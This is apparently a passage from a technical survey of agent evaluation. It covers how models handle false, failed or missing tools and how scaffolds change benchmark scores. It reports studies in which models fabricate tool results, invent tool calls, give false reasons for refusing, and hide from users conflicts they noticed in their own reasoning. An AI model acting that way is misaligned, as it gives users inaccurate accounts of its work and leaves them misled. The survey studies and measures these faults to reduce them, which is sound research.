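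The source of the false content can also matter. Six models adopted a false number 40.2% of the time when it came from the code executor, but only 1.8% of the time when it was in the user's message. The prompt for the tool version also told the models to use the tool to solve the problem, which may explain part of the gap. With search results, adoption was about as high when the user supplied the text.

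### Doubts that never reach the user

Some agents notice the conflict and still pass on the false result. Yang and colleagues examined the reasoning of six models in cases where they adopted the false result. Only the two Qwen models show their full reasoning, so the figures for those two are the most useful.

| Runs that adopted a false result | Qwen3-30B, search | Qwen3-235B, search | Qwen3-30B, code | Qwen3-235B, code |
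|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions a conflict | 49.9% | 59.3% | 87.9% | 96.0% |
| Reasoning mentions the correct value | 17.6% | 28.5% | 73.0% | 64.2% |
| Final answer warns the user | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 6.9% |

The first row probably overstates how often the models suspected the tool, because the judge also counted remarks about rounding and formatting. The second row is harder to dismiss, because in most of the code runs the right number appeared in the model's reasoning and the wrong one in its answer.

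Across all 14 models, 4.2% of the adopted search and code answers included a warning. Most of these warnings came from Muse Glimmer, which included one in about half of its adopted search answers. Without Muse Glimmer, the share falls to 1.5%. A user who sees only the final answer therefore has almost no way to tell that something went wrong. A builder who keeps the trajectories can search them for such conflicts, at least with models that expose their reasoning.

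### When the tool returns nothing usable

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, studied what models do when a tool returns no usable value. They wrote 1,024 questions about 16 fictional internal systems, such as a bank's accounts or a warehouse's stock. Each question asked for a value that the model could get only from its one tool. The scaffold forced the model to call the tool, and every call returned the same unusable response, so retrying couldn't help.

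Another model sorted the answers into four groups. An honest report withholds the value and blames the failed tool. An unfaithful refusal also withholds it but gives a false reason, such as "I am not able to access account balances". A hedged answer gives a value with a warning, and a fabrication gives one without. The dishonest rate is the share of fabrications and unfaithful refusals:

DR = (F + U) / N

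The main results cover the 688 items whose answers the tool was supposed to provide, with 86 items for each of eight kinds of failure. The deployment prompt includes an instruction to base the answer on the value the tool returns, and the neutral prompt omits it. The table gives dishonesty rates in percent.

| What the tool returned | Neutral prompt | Deployment prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Status "ok", value replaced by "[REDACTED]" | 30.2 | 45.3 |
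| Status "ok", value corrupted, such as "#Zx!!" | 16.3 | 23.3 |
| Status "ok", value out of date or unavailable | 7.0 | 18.6 |
| Status "ok", needed field absent | 11.6 | 14.0 |
| Status "ok", no data | 5.8 | 8.1 |
| Status "ok", cut off before the value | 8.1 | 3.5 |
| Status "error", server error | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Status "error", timeout | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| All failures | 10.17 | 14.10 |

With the deployment prompt, the model gave no dishonest answers to the 172 items in which the tool returned an explicit error. Sethi and colleagues conclude that signalling the error matters more than anything else they varied. The size of the effect is less certain than the range of dishonesty rates, from 0% to 45.3%, suggests. The two highest rates come from tool responses that put something in place of the value, and the answer "The current balance is #Zx!!" counts as a fabrication even though it would fool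 hardly anyone. The gap is 8.1 percentage points in the fairer comparison between an explicit error and an "ok" with no data.

The prompts that come with popular agent frameworks don't prevent the problem. The rate of dishonest responses was 24.67% with CrewAI's prompt, 13.41% with LlamaIndex's and 12.06% with smolagents'. The first two figures come from a simpler protocol in which the model responded once to a recorded exchange, so they aren't directly comparable with the third. Sethi and colleagues also read the prompts of nine frameworks and found that none specified what the model should do when a tool fails.

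Most of this evidence comes from one older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model from the same family. The researchers tested three other models, all small or from 2025, under only three of the prompts. All three fabricated more often with the deployment prompt than with the neutral one, by 6 to 17 points.

### Partial data and visible errors

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) used a more realistic setting and some newer models. The agents worked on multi-step tasks with real files, databases and a local web server, while the scaffold introduced nine kinds of fault. Each task had another route to the answer. Across 2,100 runs, the agents recovered in 45.6%, reported failure or gave no result in 37.1%, and fabricated an answer in 17.3%. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated answers in 5.5% of its runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 19.0%, although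 the two recovered almost equally often.

Agents fabricated answers most often when they received partial data, in 38.3% of runs. In one case, an agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported total revenue of 32,000 dollars instead of 48,750. That answer matches the tool result, so checking it against the tool result would not catch the error.

Unlike in the simpler test, visible errors did not eliminate fabrication here. The fabrication rate was 15.3% when the system denied permission and 14.7% after timeouts. The two tests may differ because longer tasks give an agent more material to build an answer from. Builders shouldn't assume that clear error messages are enough to prevent fabrication.

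### When the tool does not exist

In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested whether models invent tools. They collected 296 tools and wrote two requests for each. In the first, the user asked for a tool by name, such as get_restaurant_address, but the model had no tools. In the second, the user described a task, but the model had only an irrelevant tool. In response to a request of the first kind, one model said it had used the tool and gave the restaurant's address as "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA".

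Models trained to reason did worse than their ordinary counterparts in every pair. The table gives the share of responses in which the model invented or misused a tool.

| | No tools: ordinary | No tools: reasoning | Irrelevant tool: ordinary | Irrelevant tool: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.8% | 74.3% | 54.7% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.1% | 8.8% | 46.6% | 50.7% |
| DeepSeek (V3 and R1) | 10.8% | 17.6% | 33.8% | 42.6% |
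| Kimi K2 | 1.0% | 4.4% | 15.5% | 21.3% |

The largest increase came from training a model to use tools. Yin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning on tasks with simulated tools. Its rate in the test without tools rose from 34.8% to 90.2% when it had to reason before each call, but only to 41.4% when it called tools without reasoning first. The researchers attribute the difference to the reasoning step. But the reasoning version also learned the task far better. Its reward rose from 0.22 to 0.45, while the other version's reached only 0.28, so the difference may partly reflect how well each version learned to use tools.

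Reasoning helps with some other faults. In Kaynar and colleagues' experiment, removing reasoning raised fabrication by 8.3 points, and the Qwen models in the false-results experiment adopted fewer plausible errors when reasoning was on. A builder can't infer how a model handles one fault from how it handles another.

A tool-trained model that invents tool results scores too low when tested without tools, which inflates the tool's measured benefit. The override rate also changes, because fewer questions count as answerable by the model alone. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.45 on its tool tasks after training, but that score would not reveal the problem.

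The 90.2% figure does not predict results in ordinary tests of bare models, because the users in this experiment asked for a tool by name, no question could be answered without one, and the system prompt never said that there were no tools. The judge also counted any direct answer as a hallucination. A tester should tell the model that no tools are available and count answers that mention a tool call separately from other wrong answers.

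### Remedies for false results

Yang and colleagues tried several prompts on six models. The most balanced prompt required the model to make one follow-up check of a different kind, looking for independent counterevidence, whenever a result conflicted with its knowledge or the task. Another required it to compare every important result with its existing knowledge. The table shows how often the models adopted plausible errors and, after the semicolon, how accurate they were when the results were correct, both in percent.

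| | Search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 75.4; 94.2 | 39.0; 68.1 | 40.2; 99.8 |
| Verify conflicts with another call | 70.0; 94.2 | 35.2; 69.9 | 30.4; 99.9 |
| Compare with prior knowledge | 67.6; 90.9 | 29.3; 63.7 | 31.2; 100.0 |

The verification prompt did not lower accuracy, but it added an extra call when the model followed it. Its effect varied a lot. It cut GPT-5.4 nano's adoption of code errors from 60.4% to 31.3% but did not reduce its adoption of search errors. The overall improvement in search was small, but it might be larger on the real web, because the extra searches in the experiment also returned false answers. The comparison prompt lowered accuracy in search, mostly because Qwen3-30B fell from 90.7% to 71.5%.

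Reliability labels helped slightly when the prompt told the model to consider them. Adoption fell from 75.4% to 70.3% when each false search result was labelled "Low", and was 74.9% when each was labelled "High". Without the instruction, the labels had no clear effect. The experiment labelled only false results, so it can't show how many correct ones a model would reject because of a "Low" label. Using these labels also requires a way to identify which results are unreliable.

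Retraining the models did little better. Rewarding them for preferring resistance over adoption lowered adoption by about 1 to 5 points. Training gpt-oss-20b on examples of good answers raised its adoption by about 10 to 12 points and lowered its accuracy by 9 to 11.

### Remedies for failed and missing tools

The most effective prompt gave the model a way to report failure. Sethi and colleagues required the model to begin its answer with either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED", and listed what counted as a failure, such as an error, an empty result or unreadable text. The dishonest rate fell from 14.10% to 0.87%. Of the 688 items, 92 improved and one got worse. Telling the model to check the result, without giving it a failure option, lowered the rate only to 6.54%.

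The same line also reduced the rate in other scaffolds, from 28.29% to 6.09% with CrewAI's prompt on half of the domains, from 13.41% to 3.56% with LlamaIndex's, and from 12.06% to 5.81% with smolagents'. The scaffold can read the line automatically. When the line contained FAILED, the rest of the answer was honest more than 99% of the time, while nearly half of the answers without the line were fabrications.

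The experiment did not measure how often the line makes a model write FAILED when the tool result is good, because every tool result in it was unusable. A model that wrote FAILED every time would have got a perfect score. If 5% of an agent's tool results are unusable, in the same mix as in the study, the line prevents about 0.66 dishonest answers per 100 questions. If a dishonest answer and a needless refusal do equal harm, the line is then worth having only if the model wrongly writes FAILED on fewer than 0.7% of good results. If a dishonest answer does ten times as much harm, the limit is about 7%. A builder has to run the prompt on good results to measure the actual rate.

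Other remedies cost more or solve less of the problem:

| Remedy | Measured effect | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| A stronger model monitors the agent, and code checks its answer against the tool results | Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8%, and correct recovery rose from 45.6% to 56.3% | 6.4 extra model calls per run, against 11 steps by the agent |
| An instruction not to use tools that the prompt doesn't provide | Invented tools fell from 90.2% to 87.5% | Almost no loss in tool use, but little benefit |
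| Training the model to prefer admitting that a tool is missing | Invented tools fell from 90.2% to 55.8% | Reward on simulated tool tasks fell from 0.45 to 0.34 |

The first row comes from Kaynar and colleagues, and the other two from Yin and colleagues. An early version of the monitor asked a model whether the answer looked fabricated, and it rejected nearly as many correct answers as wrong ones. The later version uses code to check whether the answer's main values appear in a tool result and to recalculate totals, but it would still accept a total calculated from half a sales table.

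A small classifier is another option. Ivanov and colleagues trained a model with 2 billion parameters on their own data. It scored 95.4 out of 100 on average at recognising correct answers and three of the error types, compared with about 65 for large models given only a prompt. Much of the training and test data came from the same automatic edits, so the gap may be smaller on natural errors.

Error messages work better when they explain what to do. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) kept the failed call in the history and added a message in the user role stating whether to retry, correct the call or stop. On ToolMaze, a test of recovery from tool failures, success after explicit errors rose by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. The messages produced no measurable gain on 24 tasks that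 mixed visible failures with silently corrupted data. The scaffold can write such a message only if it detects the failure.

### Adding the faults to a test

For the small search agent, this suggests detecting failures in the scaffold where possible. If a page comes back blank or contains only a login form, the scaffold can replace it with an explicit error and suggest opening another result. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, the error can list the two that do. The prompt can add the status line and the instruction to verify conflicts. The builder can then test these changes on questions that the agent normally answers correctly:

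1. Run each question three times with the search-off prompt. Mark the questions the model gets right at least twice.
2. Run the agent with search and save every tool result.
3. Repeat the runs with one planted fault at a time, as in the table below.
4. Repeat them once more with the saved results unchanged, to count needless refusals and extra calls.

| Fault | How to plant it on the Calder Quay question | What to count |
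|---|---|---|
| Lasting false result | Replace "Tomas Reid" with another name in every result | adoption, override and warnings |
| Brief false result | Make the same change in the first search only | whether a later search corrects the answer |
| Silent failure | Return an empty article with the status "ok" | invented names and false reasons |
| Visible failure | Return an error for the same article | invented names, retries and use of other pages |
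| Missing tool | Remove fetch_page and ask the agent to open the article | invented calls and page contents |

The tester should also decide in advance what counts as a good response. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents refrain from acting when they should, accepts an answer that clearly marks what the agent couldn't verify, but not one that works around a failed tool and presents the result as complete. Kaynar and colleagues, however, count a valid workaround as correct. If fetch_page fails and the agent finds Reid's name in a search excerpt, accepting the answer would be sensible as long as the agent cites the excerpt and doesn't claim to have read the article.

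## Comparing agents with bare models and with each other

Deliberately making tools fail shows how one agent handles those failures. People mostly use published scores to decide whether an agent beats the bare model, or whether one model is better than another. The tests behind two scores often differ in several ways at once, so a reader can't tell which difference caused the gap.

### What to compare with what

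Each of a tester's three questions needs its own baseline and its own list of things to keep the same.

| Question | Compare with | Keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| What can the model do alone? | other bare models | the prompt, including a statement that no tools are available; reasoning setting; token limit; attempts |
| What does the scaffold add? | the same model without it, using as many tokens as the agent | weights, questions, reasoning setting, attempts, total token budget |
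| What can the whole system do? | other complete systems, or whatever does the job now | questions, grading, number of final answers, limit on money or time |

A scaffold usually comes with its own tools, so its gain combines the effects of the loop, the prompts and the tools. To separate the effect of the tools from the rest, the tester has to give the model the same tools and search engine with and without the scaffold. Tests that compare how well models search should also use the same engine for every model. Google DeepMind's FACTS Search benchmark, for example, gives every model the same search tool.

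The reasoning setting can matter more than the scaffold. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in five scaffolds on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting emails and listings. Each model ran at three reasoning settings, with three attempts at each combination. GPT-6.2 Astra passed 50.5% of attempts at its lowest setting and 66.4% at its highest. It ranked fourth when results were averaged over all three settings, but first at the highest setting. Two providers' "high" settings may produce different amounts of reasoning, so matching the names of the settings isn't enough for a fair comparison.

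A tester should also check that the setting takes effect. Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks, ran gpt-oss-120b through several hosting companies. One of them, reached through an intermediary, never received the correct reasoning setting, so the model performed the same at all three reasoning levels. Epoch AI also cites a report by the developer MiniMax that the same model's score on a customer-service test differed by 23 points between two programming interfaces. Testers should therefore also keep the host and the interface the same.

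The number of attempts is just as easily overlooked, though it is simpler to control. In ShellBench, 42.9% of single attempts passed, while 59.9% of groups of three attempts contained at least one pass. Giving an agent three attempts and the bare model one could therefore make two equally good systems appear 17 points apart.

### Matching the budget

An agent may read and write many times more text than a bare model does. Some of its gain may come from this extra computation, which the bare model could also have used. One way to check is to have the bare model answer each question several times, take the most common answer, and choose the number of repeats so that the token use matches the agent's. For the small search agent, four versions separate most of the possible causes:

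| Version | What it has |
|---|---|
| A | the bare model, one answer |
| B | the bare model, the most common of several answers, with the agent's average token use |
| C | one search using the user's question, then an answer |
| D | the full agent, with follow-up searches and opened pages |

The difference between B and A measures the value of extra computation, and the difference between D and B measures what the scaffold and its tools add at an equal budget. Comparing D with C shows whether the full loop improves on a single search enough to justify using it. B might do as well as D on a logic puzzle, but on the Calder Quay question, a vote over a thousand of its answers could still fail to produce the name Tomas Reid.

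An equal token limit doesn't guarantee equal use, and one scaffold may need more text than another to finish the same job. *Mingbird* (2026), a comparison of scaffolds for small models that run on a user's own computer, kept budgets the same across all versions. A tester can then raise the limit for a scaffold that seems short of tokens and see whether its score changes. Teams of agents need the same check, since Tran and Kiela found that the teams' advantage mostly disappeared at equal thinking budgets.

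### When the ranking depends on the scaffold

Let A(m, s) be the accuracy of model m in scaffold s. The *scaffold effect* for a model is the change in its accuracy when only the scaffold changes:

E(m) = A(m, s₂) − A(m, s₁)

The *interaction* is the difference between two models' scaffold effects:

I = E(m₁) − E(m₂)

Two models from ShellBench are a useful example. Pi is a simple open scaffold, and Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. The figures are percentages of attempts that passed.

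| | Pi | Claude Code | Scaffold effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.3 | 55.4 | −9.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.0 | 63.0 | +2.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra's lead | +4.3 | −7.6 | −11.9 |

The interaction is −9.9 − 2.0 = −11.9 points, which is also the change in GPT-6 Astra's lead shown in the bottom row. The ranking reverses because this change is negative and larger in size than the original lead of 4.3 points. An interaction of −3 points would only have reduced the lead to 1.3 points, and with no interaction the lead would have been the same in both scaffolds. Averaging over all five scaffolds hides the reversal, because the two models' averages are 62.5% and 61.9%.

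If the four scores have independent errors of the same size, the standard error of the interaction is √2 times that of one scaffold effect, so measuring it with the same precision takes twice as many questions. Each score above comes from 900 attempts, so the standard error of the interaction is about 3.3 points or less for these 100 tasks. Chance would rarely produce an interaction of −11.9, although this pair was chosen from many in the ShellBench table because it reverses.

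### Three scaffolds on GAIA

Starace measured both quantities on GAIA with the three loops described earlier: ReAct, planner-actor-rater and planner-then-executor. Five models each attempted 53 Level 1 questions and 86 harder Level 2 questions three times with each loop. GAIA's official program graded the answers, so no model acted as judge. Starace published the hypotheses and design before collecting data.

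The table gives percent accuracy on Level 2. In cells with two figures, the first counts runs that ended in the error from Anthropic's page reader as wrong, and the second excludes them.

| | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 42.6 / 50.7 | 22.5 / 24.5 | 20.2 / 26.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 62.0 / 74.4 | 59.7 / 71.0 | 9.7 / 22.1 |
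| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 69.8 / 83.7 | 65.5 / 82.4 | 14.0 / 27.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 5.8 |

Starace's main result, the 28-point gap for Opus, depends on how one treats the faulty runs, all of which used a Claude model in one of the two planning designs. Excluding these runs assumes that Opus would have answered correctly as often in them as in its other runs. That seems optimistic, because the error appeared after the scaffold had deleted old tool calls to save space. This happens in long runs, and therefore probably on harder questions. If Opus had answered correctly in half of its 43 faulty planner-actor-rater runs, the gap would be 22 points.

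The tools also differed. The ReAct version kept the evaluation library's standard set, which had a web browser instead of a search tool and no text editor. The two planning designs shared one set of tools, so comparing them better isolates the effect of the loop. For Opus, they were 1.3 points apart without the faulty runs and 4.3 points apart with them. Most of the 28-point difference may therefore come from replacing the browser with search.

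The clean pair still shows a large interaction between language model and scaffold. Haiku scored 20 to 26 points higher with the planner-actor-rater design than with planner-then-executor, while Gemini scored 11 points lower. Starace also tested for an interaction across the whole experiment by comparing two statistical models. One assumed that each scaffold changes the odds of success by the same factor for every language model, and the other let the factor differ between language models. The second fitted far better (χ² between 81 and 122 with 8 degrees of freedom, p < 0.0001). This test includes the ReAct runs, so it can't show whether the models responded differently to the loops or to the tools.

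A third problem is that the models ran with reasoning switched off. Starace had planned to leave it on, but pilot runs showed the cost varied unpredictably between providers. A model that can't reason before it acts may benefit more from a separate planning step, so the gains from planning could be smaller in ordinary use.

Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. Without the faulty runs, this was true of the Claude models on Level 1, where the gaps between scaffolds were 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On Level 2, Opus had the largest gap of the three. Opus's gap on Level 1 may have been small because it answered most of those questions correctly in every scaffold, which left little room for a difference.

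In this experiment, the ranking of Opus and Gemini reverses between the two agent designs only if the faulty runs are excluded. Gemini led by 13.6 points with ReAct. With the planner-actor-rater design, excluding the faulty runs puts Opus ahead by 8.5 points, while counting them as wrong puts Gemini ahead by 5.4.

### How large a gap chance can produce

The best score minus the worst is never negative, so it is positive on average even when the scaffolds are equally good. For three equally good scaffolds whose estimated scores have independent, normally distributed errors with standard error σ:

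expected gap = (3 / √π) × σ ≈ 1.69σ

If equally accurate scaffolds each answer a different set of questions, their scores will differ by chance. The average gap between the highest and lowest scores is about 1.13σ for two scaffolds, 1.69σ for three and 2.33σ for five, where σ is the standard error of one scaffold's score. With 86 questions, one attempt at each and a true accuracy of 75%, σ is about 4.7 percentage points, so the average gap for three scaffolds would be about 7.9 points.

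Using the same questions for every scaffold reduces the expected gap, because an unusually hard set lowers all the scores together. If the correlation between any two scores is ρ, the gap shrinks to 1.69σ√(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.5 would reduce it from 7.9 points to 5.6.

Repeated attempts also help, but only up to a point. For n shared questions and r attempts at each, the variance of the difference between two scaffolds is:

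Var(D) = (v + 2w / r) / n

Here w is the average variance between repeated runs on the same question, and v measures how much the true scaffold effect varies from question to question. Adding questions shrinks both parts, but adding attempts per question shrinks only the part that contains w.

GPT-5.5's best and worst scaffolds on GAIA Level 2 differed by 5.8 points, and by these formulas chance alone would produce a gap of about 4 points. This estimate uses a standard error of about 3.4 points for the difference between two scaffolds, which Starace's pairwise intervals imply. All three of those intervals for GPT-5.5 include zero. Starace treats the 95% interval for the gap between best and worst, from 1.9 to 13.2, as weak evidence of a real effect because it excludes zero, but an interval for best minus worst will nearly always exclude zero. The gaps for Haiku and Opus are far too large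 to explain by chance.

### Evidence for large effects

The most extreme example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores with two scaffolds. In the Standard version, which is the same for all providers, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. The table gives the scores in percent and the total cost of each run in thousands of dollars.

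| Reasoning setting | Standard score | Adapter score | Gap in points | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 | 35.9 | 26 | 17 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 39.1 | 37 | 18 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 45.1 | 41 | 19 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 59.8 | 48 | 19 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 80.5 | 38 | 21 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 61.5 | 50 | 23 |

OpenAI announced the model with a figure of 99.9%. The best Standard score is 62.7%, but at a different reasoning setting. When both use the same setting, the Adapter scores 35.9 to 80.5 points higher than Standard. The Adapter was also cheaper at every setting, probably because the model did not have to work out the same things again after each request.

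Both scores are valid, and ARC Prize now publishes both. It uses the Standard scaffold to compare models under one minimal interface, and the Adapter to see what a model can do with the features its provider built for it. The comparison covers only one model, so it shows how much the scaffold changes that model's score, but not whether another provider's model would gain as much.

The scaffold can also have a large effect on programming scores. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. In published scores that Guo and colleagues collected for the same test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 52.8% in a minimal scaffold called mini-SWE-agent and 63.7% in its developer's own scaffold. The newer Gemini 3 Pro scored 74.2% and 76.2%, respectively. The gap may shrink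 as models learn to manage with less help, but these scores come from different teams and may differ in other ways.

In *AgencyBench*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran six models in three scaffolds on ten long projects, such as building a board game in stages. The table shows average scores out of 100 for the three proprietary models.

| | Researchers' scaffold | Anthropic's | OpenAI's |
|---|---|---|---|
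| GPT-5.2 | 57.4 | 53.5 | 58.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50.8 | 71.3 | 47.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.3 | 45.9 | 46.9 |

Li, Shi and colleagues conclude that models do best in their own developer's scaffold. GPT-5.2 led Anthropic's Opus by 6.6 points in the researchers' scaffold but trailed it by 17.8 in Anthropic's. The evidence is weak, since GPT-5.2 gained only 1.3 points from OpenAI's scaffold and the comparison covered only ten projects.

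Other results show that models don't always do best in their own developer's scaffold. In Zeng and colleagues' office tasks, a Claude model did worse inside Anthropic's framework than outside it. In ShellBench, Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest in Hermes, which Anthropic didn't make, and GPT-6 Astra scored slightly higher in Pi than in OpenAI's Codex. But all five GPT models in ShellBench did worst in Claude Code, so a rival developer's scaffold may still be a poor choice.

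### Evidence for small effects

ShellBench's averages over models look very different from the ARC-AGI-3 scores. Across the 18 models that ran in all five scaffolds, the average pass rate was between 42.2% and 44.7% in every scaffold. For a typical model, the best and worst scaffolds were 8.3 percentage points apart. Chance may account for up to 4 of those points, by the formula for five scaffolds. Within a typical scaffold, the best and worst models were 47.9 points apart.

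ShellBench has some weaknesses. Several of its researchers maintain OpenClaw, one of the five scaffolds compared, although OpenClaw came third. GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the models under test, also judged 90 of the 100 tasks. It agreed with human graders on 89.9% of the individual requirements they checked. Missing a single requirement fails the whole task, so the scores partly measure attention to detail. On one task, 828 of 846 attempts chose the right restaurant, but only 220 passed, mostly because the answers did not name the required sources.

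In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models in three open scaffolds on 50 programming tasks. For each model, pass rates differed by 0 to 8 points between scaffolds, and most of these differences could be due to chance. With so few tasks, the study could easily miss a true difference of 5 points. The number of tokens used per solved task varied by a factor of up to 40. Each scaffold also tended to fail in the same way with both models. OpenCode, for example, produced loops in which the agent did nothing until time ran out.

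*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion. For models with downloadable weights, the choice of scaffold affected cost more than accuracy, which also agrees with Liu and Han's programming experiment.

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) tests one model in eight configurations, including Claude Code, Codex, Pi, mini-SWE-agent and three modes of DeepSeek's own scaffold, with the same tasks and model settings in each. DeepSeek reports that the model's performance on two programming tests carried over well between configurations. On ShellBench's everyday tasks, the model's pass rate ranged from 34.1% in Codex to 43.8% in Claude Code, so the programming result may not hold for other kinds of work.

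### METR's test of Claude Code and Codex

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested whether its general scaffolds cause it to underestimate models. Readers had suspected that products built for programming would do much better than these scaffolds. METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an agent completes in about half of its attempts.

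METR compared Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct with the same model in Claude Code, and GPT-5 in Triframe with the same model in Codex. Before every step, Triframe requests advice, generates several possible actions, rates them and carries out the highest-rated one. ReAct and Triframe were reasonable baselines because preliminary tests suggested that each was the better of METR's scaffolds for its model.

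METR estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random samples from the results and recalculating the time horizon. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference is statistically significant, though the GPT-5 result leans towards METR's own scaffold. This is evidence against a large advantage for the commercial products, but it doesn't prove that the scaffolds are equally good.

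The token limit could have confounded the comparison. Each model had the same limit in both scaffolds, 8 million tokens for Opus and 16 million for GPT-5. Opus in Claude Code still seemed to be improving near its limit, so METR raised the limit to 32 million, but the preliminary time horizon barely changed.

The commercial scaffolds may still have been at a disadvantage, because people normally use them interactively. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering further help, although no user was there to reply. Opus in Claude Code sometimes followed its to-do list to the end and submitted a poor solution instead of starting again. The results therefore apply to unattended work and provide little evidence of how useful the products are to a programmer who checks in regularly.

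### Why the results disagree

One reason is that some studies report the largest effect they found and others report a typical one. "Up to 15 points" and "a median of 8.3 points" can describe similar data.

Scaffolds also differ more in some comparisons than in others. In ARC-AGI-3, one version of the scaffold discards the model's hidden reasoning after every request. In GAIA, one scaffold had a browser and the others had search. By contrast, most coding scaffolds let the model run commands and read and edit files, so a capable model can use much the same method in each. A scaffold seems more likely to have a large effect when it changes what information reaches the model.

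The choice of models matters too. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that for long tasks and models of similar ability, the scaffold often affects the score more than the model does. One of their examples is SWE-bench Pro, a harder programming test. Six leading models were within 4.9 points of one another in a standard scaffold, while Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points when it moved to Claude Code. They propose dividing the variance of the scores in a grid into three parts:

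total variance = variance between models' averages + variance between scaffolds' averages + interaction

Applying this formula to ShellBench's published scores gives very different answers for different groups of models:

| Share of the variance | All 18 models | Five highest-scoring models |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 94% | 19% |
| Scaffold | less than 1% | 40% |
| Interaction, including chance | 5% | 41% |

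Among all 18 models, the choice of model explains nearly all the variation in results, because the strongest model passed more than three times as many attempts as the weakest. Among the top five, it explains about a fifth. This supports the argument by Zhang and colleagues, but choosing the five highest scorers guarantees that their scores will be close. Much of the 40% explained by the scaffold also comes from Claude Code, the scaffold on which all four non-Claude models in this group did worst. A different top five could give different shares.

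A buyer can therefore mostly ignore the scaffold when choosing between a strong model and a weak one, but not when choosing among the top models, because a lead of a few points may disappear in another scaffold.

### Cost per solved task

When accuracy is similar, cost can decide the choice. The usual measure includes the money spent on failures:

cost per solved task = total cost of all attempts / number of tasks solved = c / p

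Here c is the average cost of an attempt and p is the share of attempts that succeed. The ShellBench figures below are estimates from list prices and exclude the cost of grading.

| | Cost per attempt | Pass rate | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $0.19 | 61.4% | $0.31 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $0.56 | 58.8% | $0.95 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $1.10 | 62.5% | $1.76 |

The averages understate the cost of the final gain in accuracy. Moving from GPT-6.1 Sol to GPT-6 Astra adds $0.91 per attempt and raises measured accuracy by 1.1 percentage points, though the true difference may be zero. At those figures, each additional task solved costs about $83.

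Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a lower price per token than Claude Opus 4.7, but on Level 1 of GAIA with ReAct it cost more per correct answer ($0.44 versus $0.24) because it used more tokens and got fewer answers right. On Level 2, the cost per correct answer ranged from $0.23 for Gemini with planner-then-executor, which was also the most accurate combination, to $1.20 for Sonnet with planner-actor-rater. The page-reader error inflated the $1.20 figure, which falls to $0.97 without the faulty runs.

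Cost per solved task can also favour a cheap system that fails often. An agent that costs one cent per task and solves 10% of its tasks has a cost per solved task of 10 cents, but the other 90% remain unsolved. The measure also ignores the harm done by wrong answers. It works best for comparing systems with similar accuracy, and the accuracy should always appear next to it.

### One scaffold, the best scaffold or a full grid

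Epoch AI considers one standard scaffold, such as mini-SWE-agent, usually sufficient for comparing models. This is inexpensive and treats every model alike, but the chosen scaffold may still favour some models. For example, Fable 5.2 would beat GPT-6 Astra if Claude Code were the standard scaffold, but would lose if Pi were.

How much the scaffold does also affects the result. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a test in which the scaffold handled every critical step and the models tied. When the models had to do everything themselves, their scores differed, but the weakest models' scores reflected both bad decisions and simple copying failures.

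Letting each model use its best scaffold is closer to how people choose a product. Epoch AI recommends using leading products such as Claude Code to find the limit of what current systems can do, but warns that tailoring the scaffold to each model risks tuning it to the test. Choosing the highest-scoring scaffold also gives an advantage to teams that try more versions. If the scaffolds are equally good, the highest scorer of three will score on average 0.85 standard errors above its true accuracy, and the highest of five will score 1.16 above. Testers can avoid this bias by choosing the scaffold on one set of questions and reporting its score on another.

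The result then applies to the model and scaffold together. For example, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* lists Kimi K3 in mini-SWE-agent at 97.5% and GPT-6 Astra in Codex at 96.9%. This difference is too small to rank the two systems, and even a large one would not show which model was better.

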